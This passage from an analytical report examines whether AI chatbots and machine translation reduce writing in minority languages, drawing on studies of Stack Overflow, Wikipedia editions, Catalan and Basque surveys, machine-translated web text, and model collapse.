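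Device settings may also affect which language speakers use with AI. According to the Associació de Municipis per la Independència's *El català en temps d'IA* (2026), an article from a group of pro-independence Catalan municipalities, all 12 of the main commercial chatbots can write Catalan, but only about 5 million of the 25 million devices in Catalan-speaking areas have Catalan as their preferred language. The share should be well below 100% because many people in these areas don't speak Catalan, but in a language survey reported in Ara's *Only 13% of Catalan speakers maintain Catalan*, half the population said they usually start conversations in Catalan. If those people often keep their phones in Spanish, apps may greet them in Spanish however good the models are at Catalan.

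The title of the Ara article refers to the fact that only 13% of Catalan speakers carry on in Catalan when someone replies in Spanish. Politeness probably explains much of this, and people may feel less need to be polite to a chatbot. But if Catalan speakers keep some of this habit with chatbots, a chatbot that opens in Spanish may get most of their replies in Spanish.

Sometimes the service changes language and the speaker has no choice. ProMo Cymru's *AI and the Welsh language* lists examples from a report by the Welsh Language Commissioner, including chatbots that start a conversation in Welsh and then continue only in English. A weak model can also cause this, as when the chatbot on Curaçao answered Papiamentu in Spanish, so model quality and the language of the conversation are hard to separate. But an English greeting is the developer's choice, and the developer could change it without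 new training text.

### How to isolate quality

A convincing test would randomly assign speakers of one language to a model that is stronger or weaker in that language. The two models would have to be equally good in English, or people might prefer one for unrelated reasons. Researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model further on Papiamentu, much as the *BYOL* project added Chichewa and Māori to existing models, and check that its English had not changed. Papiamentu speakers would then rate samples of both models' writing without knowing which model wrote each one.

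In line with Chang's definition of the hypothesis, the participants would be people who can write Papiamentu and are willing to use it with a chatbot. The researchers could also randomly assign the language of the greeting and menus, so that half of each group saw Papiamentu and half English. This would show how much of the switching comes from the model and how much from the interface. All participants would be free to change language or stop using the chatbot.

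The test should run for at least a month, because five minutes is too short to change a habit. To distinguish switching language from avoiding AI, the researchers would record the share of each person's messages in Papiamentu and how many people stopped using the chatbot. They could also ask people before and after the test how good they expect the model to be in Papiamentu. The questionnaire in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) has a simple method for this, in which people imagine that their favourite chatbot scores 10 out of 10 in English and then score it in their other language. If the model's quality changed but people's expectations didn't, a lack of effect would mean only that they hadn't noticed the change.

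This would need many more people than Bush and colleagues had in their Caribbean study. Suppose that after a month 30% of the people with the weaker model were still writing mainly in Papiamentu, compared with 40% of those with the stronger one. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The total of 700 is nearly 17 times as many as in their study.

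A cheaper option, suggested by Daepp and Slaughter, is to study what happens when a company upgrades its model. In July 2024, OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o mini in the free version of ChatGPT. On OpenAI's own test, the new model's gap to English was much smaller in Amharic and Hausa but slightly larger in Northern Sotho. If speakers choose a language by comparing how well ChatGPT works in it and in English, existing users should have started writing more in Amharic and Hausa, but not in Northern Sotho. The study should follow the same people throughout, since newcomers might know less English. It could also test avoidance separately, because GPT-4o mini was still better at Northern Sotho than GPT-3.5. If people avoid AI when it is poor in their own language, more Northern Sotho speakers should have kept using ChatGPT after the upgrade, even if they still wrote in English.

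## Does using AI in another language reduce what is written and spoken in one's own?

Researchers have hardly measured whether using AI in another language reduces writing and speech in minority languages. The best evidence on step 3, in which speakers write less new text, comes from programmers writing in English, who now post far fewer questions in public because they can ask a chatbot. This suggests that chatbots can reduce public writing even in languages where they work well. Schools, governments and migration account for most of the recent gains and losses in spoken Catalan, Kurdish and Basque.

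### A prompt is not a web page

A Faroese student who asks a chatbot a question in English rather than Faroese doesn't reduce the amount of Faroese on the web, because the conversation would be private in either language. The table compares three things the student could do with the question.

| | New public text in Faroese | Faroese data for a developer | Practice in writing Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|
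| Ask on a Faroese forum | Yes | Yes, if a crawler copies the page | Yes |
| Ask a chatbot in Faroese | No | Yes, if the company keeps and uses its chats | Yes |
| Ask a chatbot in English | No | No | No |

When the student chats in English instead of Faroese, the developer gets less Faroese text and the student gets less practice in the language. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) point out in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that such data belong to the company that owns the model, so competitors can't use them. If 10,000 of the 70,000 Faroese speakers each wrote 100 words a day to a chatbot in Faroese, they would produce 365 million words a year, nearly four times the Faroese text in FineWeb2. Much of it would be repetitive or pasted from elsewhere, and the company might not train on it at all.

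AI drafts affect public text more directly. A Welsh choir secretary who asks a chatbot in English for a concert notice will probably get one in English, and may publish it instead of writing one in Welsh. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how many pages in Common Crawl contain text that AI wrote or edited. The share was lower among bilingual pages than among English-only ones, by 2.2 percentage points in February 2023 and 12.7 points in August 2026. People may therefore use AI drafts more often for English-only pages. But the detection software is less reliable outside English, and the figures can't show whether an English page replaced a bilingual one.

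A chatbot can also take readers away from small-language websites. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, worries that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers. Small editions have few volunteers to lose. The Greenlandic one had 13 active users, and someone who asks a chatbot instead of reading the Greenlandic article won't see mistakes they might have corrected.

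The effect of AI use on people's language habits is the hardest to trace. Someone who writes to a chatbot in English ten times a day may plausibly start posting in English too, but the young Welsh speakers in the Language Commissioner's survey mostly used English with one another on social media for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What happened on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. AI developers have trained models on its text, and chatbots now do much the same job as the site. Weekly posts were already falling before ChatGPT, from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Within six months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, they fell to about 40,000, a drop that would have taken roughly three years at the earlier rate.

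To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four similar forums. Two were its Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum, because OpenAI doesn't officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The others were for university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then. They fitted this equation to weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023:

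log(posts) = platform effect + week effect + β × treated

"Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after the release of ChatGPT and 0 otherwise. The platform effect accounts for lasting differences in size between the forums, and the week effect for anything that affects all of them at once, such as a holiday. β is the remaining change on Stack Overflow, an average fall of about 15% over the six months. Separate estimates for each week show the fall growing to about 25% by the end.

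del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, since some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions and used ChatGPT too. The method assumes that the five forums would otherwise have moved in parallel. They had done so before the release, which is reassuring but not proof.

Novices and experts cut back on posting by similar amounts, and readers' votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, so ChatGPT seems to have displaced good posts along with poor ones.

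Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that the decline continued. Their data covered more than two million questions about 30 programming languages. Three years after the release, the number of new questions was about 80% below the earlier trend. Something similar may be happening on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. *Coding Alone?* reports that the same people's output has become less closely tied to their participation in public discussion there.

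Stack Overflow is close to a worst case, because its users came for answers and chatbots supply them. People write in a minority language for many other reasons, such as to argue about local politics, joke with friends or show that they belong. Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people come mainly to talk to one another, has not declined as much. Facebook posts in Basque are probably more like Reddit than Stack Overflow, so they may be fairly safe from displacement by chatbots.

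### A good model can also reduce public text

On Stack Overflow, questions about Python, which has more past questions on the site than any other programming language, fell faster than questions about Prolog and Fortran, which have few. The feedback loop would lead to the opposite pattern, with writing declining most where models are weakest. Han and colleagues found the same tendency as on Python, Prolog and Fortran across all 30 programming languages, though the amount of earlier text explained only 23% of the variation in how much the trend changed. Using data from the first six months, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found larger relative declines in the most widely used languages.

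Programmers seem to have largely stopped asking in public the questions a language model can answer. Han and colleagues used a language model to sort a sample of Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions made up about 33% on average before ChatGPT, but less than 7% three years after its release. Advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Similarly, Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) found in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* that popular new articles lost more edits and views if their content resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject.

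Han and colleagues go further and conclude that basic questions declined almost only on topics with plenty of existing text. Their data support this less well than the general tendency. After the release, the weekly decline in the share of basic questions sped up by 0.13 percentage points on the data-rich topics and by 0.11 on the data-poor ones. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. The data-poor topics account for about 0.2% of the labels users attach to questions, so any estimate for them is bound to be noisy.

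If human languages behave like programming languages, a chatbot that is fluent in Faroese could reduce public writing in Faroese more than a clumsy one would. People would have less need to ask on a Faroese forum or look something up on the Faroese Wikipedia.

This protection may matter little for bilingual people, because they can already get good answers in English or Danish. If they have stopped asking on the forum, a better Faroese model would mostly move their questions from an English chat to a Faroese one. Neither chat is public, so the forum would still lose the questions. Better models could help the language by giving people practice and developers data, but the public questions probably would not come back.

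This also means that a test of step 3 should compare people who have a weak model in their language with people who have a good one, to see whether the first group publishes less in that language. The Stack Overflow studies instead show what happens when a chatbot arrives. The randomised trial of Papiamentu models outlined earlier could also make this comparison if the researchers counted, with permission, what participants posted in public.

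### Wikipedia in twelve languages

Wikipedia is a more useful case for small languages, because it supplies much of their clean text. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, studied 12 editions from January 2021 to January 2024. ChatGPT was available in the main countries where six of the languages are spoken, but unavailable in those of the other six for all or most of the first year. The table shows the change after ChatGPT's release, adjusted for season, day of the week and each language's long-term trend. Asterisks mark p-values below 0.05.

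| Language | ChatGPT available | Page views | Edits | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | +18%* | +24%* | +12%* |
| English | Yes | +8%* | +5% | +5% |
| Italian | Yes | +15%* | +7% | +7% |
| Swedish | Yes | +10%* | 0% | +5% |
| Swahili | Yes | −8%* | −10% | +17%* |
| Urdu | Yes | +9%* | −22%* | −7% |
| Amharic | No | +15%* | +8% | +2% |
| Farsi | No | +30%* | +3% | +15%* |
| Russian | No | −6% | −5% | 0% |
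| Uzbek | No | +20%* | −71%* | −47%* |
| Vietnamese | No | +21%* | −11% | −4% |

Tigrinya is missing because the paper prints identical figures for its views and its edits, which looks like a copying error.

Wikipedia views rose by about 8% on average where ChatGPT was available and by about 16% where it wasn't, so ChatGPT may have slowed the growth in readers. Reeves and colleagues found no sign that it had reduced editing. In its summary of the work, *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025), King's College London says that the most alarming predictions have not come true.

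Urdu and Swahili, the two languages in the first group with many speakers but little text, were also the only ones in it where edits fell noticeably. This is the pattern the feedback loop would produce, and the opposite of the one on Stack Overflow. But the Swahili fall could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and more people were editing in Swahili than before. Edits in Uzbek fell by far more without ChatGPT, so activity in a small edition can change a lot for other reasons. The Urdu result is worth following up, but on its own it doesn't show that ChatGPT reduced writing in Urdu.

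The study also covers only the first year, when ChatGPT was poor at Urdu and fewer people used it. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were down by about 8% on the same months of 2024, according to Pew Research Center. The foundation attributes the decline to chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Losing readers could take years to reduce the number of writers, if it does so at all. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System (2026)*, which reviews research on AI and Wikipedia, describes the effects on the community as mixed, since language models make it easier for newcomers to contribute but also raise the standard others expect of them.

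Edit counts are also becoming a worse measure of how much people write. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that a growing share of new Wikipedia articles contains AI-generated text, so an edition's edit count could stay the same while its volunteers write less.

### Barriers older than chatbots

Many people have never been able to do much online in their own language. In CircleID's *AI Is Raising the Stakes for Language Inclusion on the Internet*, Trang Nguyen, who heads the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), describes its survey of organisations that work with underserved language communities. Only about 29% said that those communities can navigate the internet in their native language. Where content in the language exists, it is mostly news and social media, while public services, teaching materials and professional tools tend to require a dominant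 language. Nguyen's examples of barriers include keyboards that lack the right letters, forms that reject email addresses in other scripts, and search engines that fail to find local pages.

The 29% is a rough figure. CODI recruited organisations through open invitations such as its *Reminder*, and groups that see a problem are more likely to answer. The respondents also spoke on behalf of communities, so the figure doesn't measure the share of people who face these barriers.

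The campaign group Whose Knowledge? reports on a survey of the menu languages of 11 websites, 12 Android apps and 16 iPhone apps, which found that more than 90% of African users need a second language to navigate such platforms. The survey covered only menus, though, and many people write Swahili or Hausa on Facebook whatever language its menus are in.

If people already use English or French for forms, searches and schoolwork, a chatbot that works best in English replaces little that they were still doing in their own language. The feedback loop should therefore have more effect in communities that write a lot online in their own language, such as Basque, Catalan and Icelandic speakers. These communities also have better language models.

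### Predictions for Southern Kurdish and South Tyrolean

The more serious claim is that absence from digital tools leads to language shift, because young people conclude that a language their phone doesn't support is useless. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) make a similar prediction about Southern Kurdish, spoken mainly in the Kermanshah, Ilam and Lorestan regions of Iran. Neither Google nor Microsoft offers translation for it, and the researchers found only about 10 hours of transcribed speech, compared with about 200 for Central Kurdish.

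They expect its speakers to divide into two groups online. One would move to Central Kurdish, which uses a similar script, has official status in Iraq and already has some tools. The other would drop Kurdish online and use the state language, Persian in Iran or Arabic in Iraq. They consider assimilation into the state languages highly likely because most speakers under 50 are already proficient in them.

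The forecast is reasonable, but it gives no date or numbers and doesn't rest on data about what Southern Kurdish speakers write online now. Checking it would take at least two measurements, some years apart, of the languages that the same people use in messages and posts. The effect of missing software would also be hard to separate from that of older pressures. Platzgummer and colleagues cite research by Weisi (2021) showing that state policies against Kurdish led parents in some regions to speak the dominant language to their children. Central Kurdish gained its place in schools, broadcasting and government largely through the Kurdistan Regional Government in Iraq, and software for the language came later.

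Their other case suggests that a lack of software isn't enough to cause language shift. About 300,000 people in the Italian province of South Tyrol use German dialects as their main everyday language. The dialects have no language code of their own, and the large general-purpose multilingual tests of AI models leave them out, although a few specialised tests include them. Yet the dialects are thriving, and people increasingly write them on WhatsApp and social networks. Platzgummer and colleagues expect speakers to use Standard German with AI and consider any risk to the dialects remote for now.

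South Tyroleans have long used Standard German for school and formal writing and dialect for almost everything else, so using chatbots in Standard German changes little. For Southern Kurdish speakers, in contrast, chatbots would add one more use to a state language that is already used in schools and offices, and that some parents may be using at home. Whether using AI in another language harms the home language probably depends on whether people are already using the home language less in other settings.

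### Catalan and Basque

Catalan shows that good digital support doesn't guarantee that people speak a language. All the main commercial chatbots can write it, and Catalan News has reported a boom in Catalan content on social media. Yet in 2023 it was the habitual language of only 32.6% of people aged 15 and over in Catalonia, according to an official survey of 8,682 people, the *Enquesta d'usos lingüístics de la població 2023* (Departament de Política Lingüística and Idescat, 2026).

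Migration explains much of the low share. The number of people who know some Catalan grew by 267,600 between 2003 and 2023, but many people moved to Catalonia from elsewhere, so Catalan speakers became a smaller share of the population. This is different from language shift, in which Catalan-speaking families would change language. The interviews took place between September 2023 and April 2024, too soon after ChatGPT's release for chatbots to have affected the result much. The survey can't show how Catalan would have fared with poor digital support, so it doesn't refute the idea that good digital support helps.

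In the Basque Autonomous Community in Spain, the share of people with at least some knowledge of Basque grew from about 36% in 1981 to 62.4% in 2021. Aranberri and Iñurrieta (2024), in *When minoritized languages encounter MT*, credit Basque-language schools, the self-government the region gained in 1979, a 1982 law promoting the language, and Basque radio and television. Most of this growth came before good Basque software existed. Yet when digital services offer both Basque and Spanish versions, Basque speakers often pick the Spanish one.

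Aranberri and Iñurrieta also asked 1,143 people what they expect machine translation to do to Basque. About 72% already used it with Basque, most of them to produce Basque text. The respondents were more hopeful than worried:

| Expectation | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| More texts will be available in Basque | 77% |
| The quality of Basque texts may get worse | 48% |
| People will write less in Basque and translate from a larger language instead | 31% |

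The third expectation is very close to step 3. Two-thirds of respondents rejected it, but people may not be good at predicting their own habits. The sample also leaned towards committed speakers, since three-quarters had an advanced command of Basque and the researchers recruited partly through a university and an association of translators. Professional translators and interpreters worried more about quality, and 67% expected a risk to it.

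The region's language statistics suggest who might stop writing in Basque. Aranberri and Iñurrieta estimate that about 68% of the population would write in Spanish and translate automatically if they needed a text in both languages. Most of them have little choice, because 38% of the population don't speak Basque and another 19% can't express themselves fully in it. When these people use machine translation, they produce Basque text that they would not have written themselves. Any decline in Basque writing is likely to come from the remaining 12%, who speak Basque well but prefer Spanish. If translation becomes good enough, some people who now prefer to write in Basque may also start writing in Spanish and translating.

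In a discussion that Aranberri and Iñurrieta held with professional translators, one participant, who also teaches translation, feared a vicious circle. Basque already relies heavily on translation and has relatively little original writing. If people leave most translation to machines trained on earlier translations, Basque may stop developing new expressions while Spanish and English continue to do so. A translator for the government of Navarre said that officials there write most documents in Spanish first and that the Basque administrative style is still taking shape, so machine translation could set that style before Basque writers have worked out their own.

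## What happens when machine-made text fills a small language's corpus?

The corpus grows, but its quality falls. People publish machine translations in the language, crawlers collect them, and the next model is trained on earlier models' mistakes. This version of the loop doesn't need step 3, because machine-made text can take up a growing share of the training data even if speakers write as much as before.

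Volunteers and researchers have shown clearly that machine translation filled several small Wikipedias and was already common on the multilingual web before ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have shown that such text makes a model worse in a real small language. The argument that it does rests on theory and on experiments in large languages.

### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Kenneth Wehr, who grew up in Germany and moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, took charge of the Greenlandic Wikipedia in about 2021. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), he began by deleting almost everything in it because he thought the edition couldn't survive otherwise.

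People who didn't speak Greenlandic had used machine translation to write much of the edition. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, a blog post on language inequality there, lists grammatical errors, meaningless words and factual absurdities among the results. Many pages looked plausible only to people who couldn't read Greenlandic.

The one active administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia had to keep finding and removing nonsense text, which came first from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate. In 2025 the sole editor asked for the edition to be closed, according to DW's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026). On 12 September 2025, a member of the Language Committee, the volunteers who decide which language editions Wikipedia has, announced that the committee had accepted the proposal. The decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, cites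 the risk of harm to the language, an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland and the lack of real users. Any remaining content was to go to the Incubator, the site where volunteers build new editions.

The committee also wrote that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. If so, most of the 13 active users on the Greenlandic data sheet mentioned earlier must have been outsiders. Because the edition had so few writers to lose, the case is weak evidence that AI drives writers away. It better supports the claim that machine text takes over where almost nobody who reads the language is checking. Greenlandic also faces older pressures that a Wikipedia free of machine text would not have changed. Eurac Research describes Danish as the language of power in the administration and the main teaching language in upper secondary schools.

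By contrast, Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, has gained its own Wikipedia. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes how a collective spent several years running workshops on coining new words and translating the site's menus. The edition has now left the Incubator, which is possible only if an edition has a core group of volunteers who are likely to keep it going.

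Wehr's deletions may not have removed the bad Greenlandic from training data. FineWeb2 includes snapshots from before 2021, so it could still contain pages he deleted that year. Nobody has published a check of whether it does, or whether any translation system has learned from them. The "doom spiral" in the magazine's title is therefore a plausible account of the Greenlandic case, but only its first step is documented.

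Other Wikipedia editions survive with a lot of machine text in them. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated to MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, though the share of words could be higher or lower. As described earlier, many small corpora consist mostly of Bible and Wikipedia pages. If Wikipedia supplied half of a language's documents, and half of those were uncorrected machine translations, a quarter of the corpus would be machine-made, without counting any machine text from other sources.

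Editors have understandable reasons for using these tools. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a review of research on automated writing for Wikipedia, notes that editors in lower-resourced languages struggle partly because few sources exist in their own language. It argues that these communities would benefit greatly from tools that help create articles. Yet only 12 of the studies it sampled looked beyond English, and only three used more than two languages.

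### How much of the web is machine-translated?

The best-known measurement comes from Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They started with pairs of sentences that software had matched as translations in Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. If an English sentence had one match in Spanish and another in Portuguese, they grouped all three. This gave them 2.2 billion groups with 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

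A sentence that exists in eight languages was probably machine-translated, because few publishers would pay for that many human translations. Thompson and colleagues tested this idea by scoring translation quality with a program trained on human ratings. The table shows how sentences change as the number of languages grows.

| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Average length in English (characters) | Translation quality score | Share of English sentences classed as conversation and opinion |
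|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 104 | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 86 | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 71 | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 60 | 68.3 | 40.1% |

Small languages are mostly near the bottom of the table. The average group covered 4.0 languages in the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 in the ten with the least. So a translated sentence in a small language typically belongs to the lowest-quality group.

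The content is poor too. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 sentences from the bottom right-hand cell and found that the vast majority came from articles that take little effort or expertise to write, such as advice on deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They saw no sign that the English versions were translations. They infer that publishers produce cheap articles in English to earn advertising revenue, then use software to translate them into many languages. A model learning a small language from this material would get a lot of such advice and comparatively little local news.

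Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of the whole web in lower-resource languages. That conclusion is less secure than the figures in the table, for several reasons:

- They could calculate the translated share of all sentences only for the 54 languages with the most text. It was 9.4% for English and 17.5% for French. For the 36 smallest languages they had no totals.
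- A sentence counts as translated if it has a match in another language, so the originals count as well as the translations.
- They measured quality only for translations between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and extended the result to smaller languages by inference.
- The software that matched the sentences prefers machine translations. It gave them similarity scores about 2.8 points higher than human ones on average, so it may have missed more of the human translations.

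There is similar evidence from ParaCrawl, another collection of translated text, though. Its team told Thompson and colleagues that in low-resource languages covered by popular translation systems, simple rules that remove the output of common translation plug-ins discard most of the translated text the project collects.

The finding applies only to languages that translation software covers. In 2020 many of the smallest languages were protected because no system could write them, so nobody could mass-produce pages in them. Adding a language to a popular translation tool provides a useful service but also removes that protection.

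Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, cite an estimate that about 30% of internet content was AI-generated as of 2025. That estimate covers all languages together, and the share in a small language could be far higher or lower.

Measuring the share of machine-made text in a small language is hard because someone first has to tell it apart from human text. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tests this in Swahili and Afrikaans. For English and Spanish, the researchers could train on professionally translated European Union documents, but for Swahili and Afrikaans they used two much smaller public collections. All the machine translations in those collections came from the same four systems used in training, so the test can't show whether a detector would recognise the output of a fifth. The researchers acknowledge that some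 of the human sentences may also have been in the translation systems' training data.

Machine text can even distort the tests that developers use to evaluate translation systems. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment with Flores, a standard test of Wikipedia sentences that humans translated into many languages. The researchers replaced the human translations with ones by GPT-4o mini and rescored several translation systems. Most scores rose, and the ranking of the systems could reverse. If machine translations got into a small language's test, developers could mistake higher scores for better translation.

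### What model collapse is

The simplest way machine text can harm a model is through errors. If a translation program gives a Greenlandic word the wrong ending on thousands of pages, the next model may train on thousands of examples of that mistake.

Even correct translations differ from what people write, and linguists call their style translationese. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, cites research by Luo and colleagues showing that machine translations stay closer to the source's sentence structure than human ones do. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) attempts to study the effect on models directly by training small ones on translated web text.

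Model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, is a further problem. It can arise even if no sentence contains an error.

The first model, trained on human text, learns common words and constructions well but learns rare ones badly because it has seen few examples of them. It therefore tends to underuse the rare forms when it writes, and the usual settings make this worse by excluding the least likely words at each point. A second model trained on this text sees fewer rare forms and uses them even less. After enough rounds, some forms disappear from the text altogether, and models trained on it have little chance of producing them.

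A little arithmetic shows why chance alone can remove a form. Suppose it makes up a fraction p of all words, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes N words. The probability that the form doesn't appear at all is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If a model produces a given word form once in every ten million words on average, a generated text of 10 million words has a 37% chance of not containing it. At 100 million words, the chance falls to 0.005%.

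In 2021 Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that translation systems tended to turn the English "president" into the French masculine *président* rather than the feminine *présidente*, in line with the imbalance in their training data. When they trained systems repeatedly on machine output, the feminine plural *présidentes* vanished. Scarcity was not the cause, since French has plenty of text. French grammar still needs the form, but a system cannot distinguish a rare, necessary form from a mistake.

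The effect can be hard to notice early on. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) put two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, through ten rounds of training on generated text. In each round, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They then measured how consistently the text used similar sentence structures for similar meanings. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the score rose to a peak of 0.47 by the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

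Someone who checked after three rounds would have concluded that the text was improving. The pattern also appeared when the researchers started from artificial text that was already completely regular, so cleaning up messy data was not the only cause of the early rise.

Guo and colleagues then tried keeping only 70% of the passages in each round. Keeping the best 70% preserved the structure, but keeping a random 70% did not. A larger model picked the best passages by scoring how well a reader could answer questions about each one, whether its statements were consistent and whether a summary kept its meaning. Such a model exists for English, but a person would have to do this for Greenlandic, and Wikipedia had someone who could.

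The experiment covers only part of what a small language would face. The researchers found that word endings became more regular in English, German and Turkish, none of which is a low-resource language, but they measured sentence structure only in English. The models had learned from human text before the experiment, but their new training text in each round was entirely machine-made, unlike text on the web.

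Mass translation also differs from training a model on its own stories because each batch of translated English articles brings new subject matter, so the content doesn't have to become less varied. But the model produces the Greenlandic word forms in those articles, and these can become less varied with each round of training.

### Why a small corpus may go first

The simplest reason is that the same amount of text makes up a larger share of a smaller corpus. Suppose someone uses software to translate 100,000 articles of 500 words each into several languages and publishes them online, adding 50 million words in each language. If this text were added to FineWeb2, it would make up 34% of all the Faroese text and 3% of the Icelandic. In English it would be 0.0004%. The translation costs the publisher about the same in every language.

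Rare forms are also easier to lose in a small language. A form that occurs once in ten million words turns up nine or ten times in FineWeb2's Faroese text, but more than a million times in its English counterpart. The first model may never learn the Faroese form properly, and its output will then contain few examples for the second model to learn from.

In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Jarvis and colleagues build on this to argue more broadly that model collapse will reach low-resource communities first and hit them hardest. They reason that anyone with a phone can now generate text, so the amount of machine text may come to follow the number of speakers, while the amount of published human text depends on money, schooling and internet access. The proportion of machine text would then be highest where people have published least.

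If every speaker of Javanese published 100 machine-made words a year, they would produce 6.9 billion words a year, at least 13 times as much as all the Javanese in FineWeb2. If every Icelander did the same, they would produce 32 million words, equal to 2% of the Icelandic in FineWeb2. On this reasoning, the languages most at risk are those with many speakers and little text, rather than the very smallest. This assumes that Javanese speakers would generate text in Javanese, but many may prefer Indonesian, the language they were taught in at school.

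Jarvis and colleagues also consider what would happen if every language had the same proportion of machine text. Large languages might then be harmed more at first, because the harm from synthetic text grows with corpus size. Their conclusion therefore depends on the proportions differing between languages, and nobody has measured those proportions for more than a few languages.

#### The hundredfold calculation

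Jarvis and colleagues cite a simplified mathematical model of collapse, by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which synthetic data raises the number of examples needed to reduce error. With purely human data, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 requires going from 1,000 examples to 10,000. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the same cut requires 100,000 examples.

Under the scaling law described earlier, which has exponent β, a tenfold cut requires 10^(1/β) times as much data. The human-only figure corresponds to β = 1 and the contaminated one to β = 0.5, so making a tenth of the data synthetic halves the exponent.

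Real language models learn more slowly than this. With the exponent of 0.41 that Longpre and colleagues fitted for English, a tenfold cut in the error from too little text would take about 275 times as much text even without contamination. If a tenth of synthetic text halved that exponent as well, it would take about 75,000 times as much, but there is no evidence that it would. The calculation is based on a simple statistical model, and the answer depends on the model's setting for the quality of the synthetic data. Jarvis and colleagues say that it may be pessimistic, but argue that collapse can only increase the amount of data needed, and that small communities can't afford more. They cite an estimate that, at conservative wages, producing a training corpus would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model on it.

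Synthetic text can help when it is deliberately made and checked, so "can only increase" goes too far. For instance, according to Common Crawl, one research team used translated text as the standard for good writing when filtering a noisy web corpus in six low-resource languages.

The calculation also assumes that the synthetic tenth stays in the corpus. A developer who could identify and discard it would lose 10% of the data and again need ten times as much for the tenfold cut. But automatic detectors may mistake unusual human writing for machine text, as Jarvis and colleagues point out. They cite as a precedent C4, an English web corpus whose makers discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", including pages by people who were reclaiming those words. In a small language with several spellings and dialects, much of the genuine text may look unusual.

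#### The experiment with GPT-2

Jarvis and colleagues support the argument with one experiment of their own. They tested GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and trained mainly on English, on sentences in several languages written in the Latin alphabet. They measured perplexity, a version of the loss that is higher when the model predicts a text less well. English and French had lower perplexity than Indonesian and Albanian. When the researchers added sentences generated by GPT-2 to the originals in each language, perplexity fell in every language, and the languages' scores began to overlap. Jarvis and colleagues interpret this as the first sign of collapse, with the smaller languages changing the most.

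The experiment doesn't support much. GPT-2 predicted Albanian poorly because it had seen so little of it, so the starting order reflects GPT-2's training data, and a model trained on many languages might rank them differently. A model also tends to predict its own writing well. Adding GPT-2's sentences to any collection should therefore lower the average perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, and should lower it most where the original sentences were hardest to predict. As the paper describes it, nobody trained a second model on the mixture, so the experiment leaves out the step that makes collapse a loop.

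The details are also inconsistent. The chart's caption gives 15,000 original and 5,000 generated sentences per language, while the text gives 16,000 and 2,000. According to the caption, the low-resource languages shifted most, but it names Swedish and Polish as the worst affected, and Anthropic's tests class Polish as high-resource. Jarvis and colleagues call the result "preliminary", though also "stark", and say that they include it only to support their position.

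### The replies

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they use the term for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in the literature. Some refer to a model getting steadily worse at predicting real text, others to the loss of rare forms, and others to extra data becoming less useful. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge using more than one. Their hundredfold calculation concerns the usefulness of extra data, while their argument about culture concerns the loss of rare forms, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

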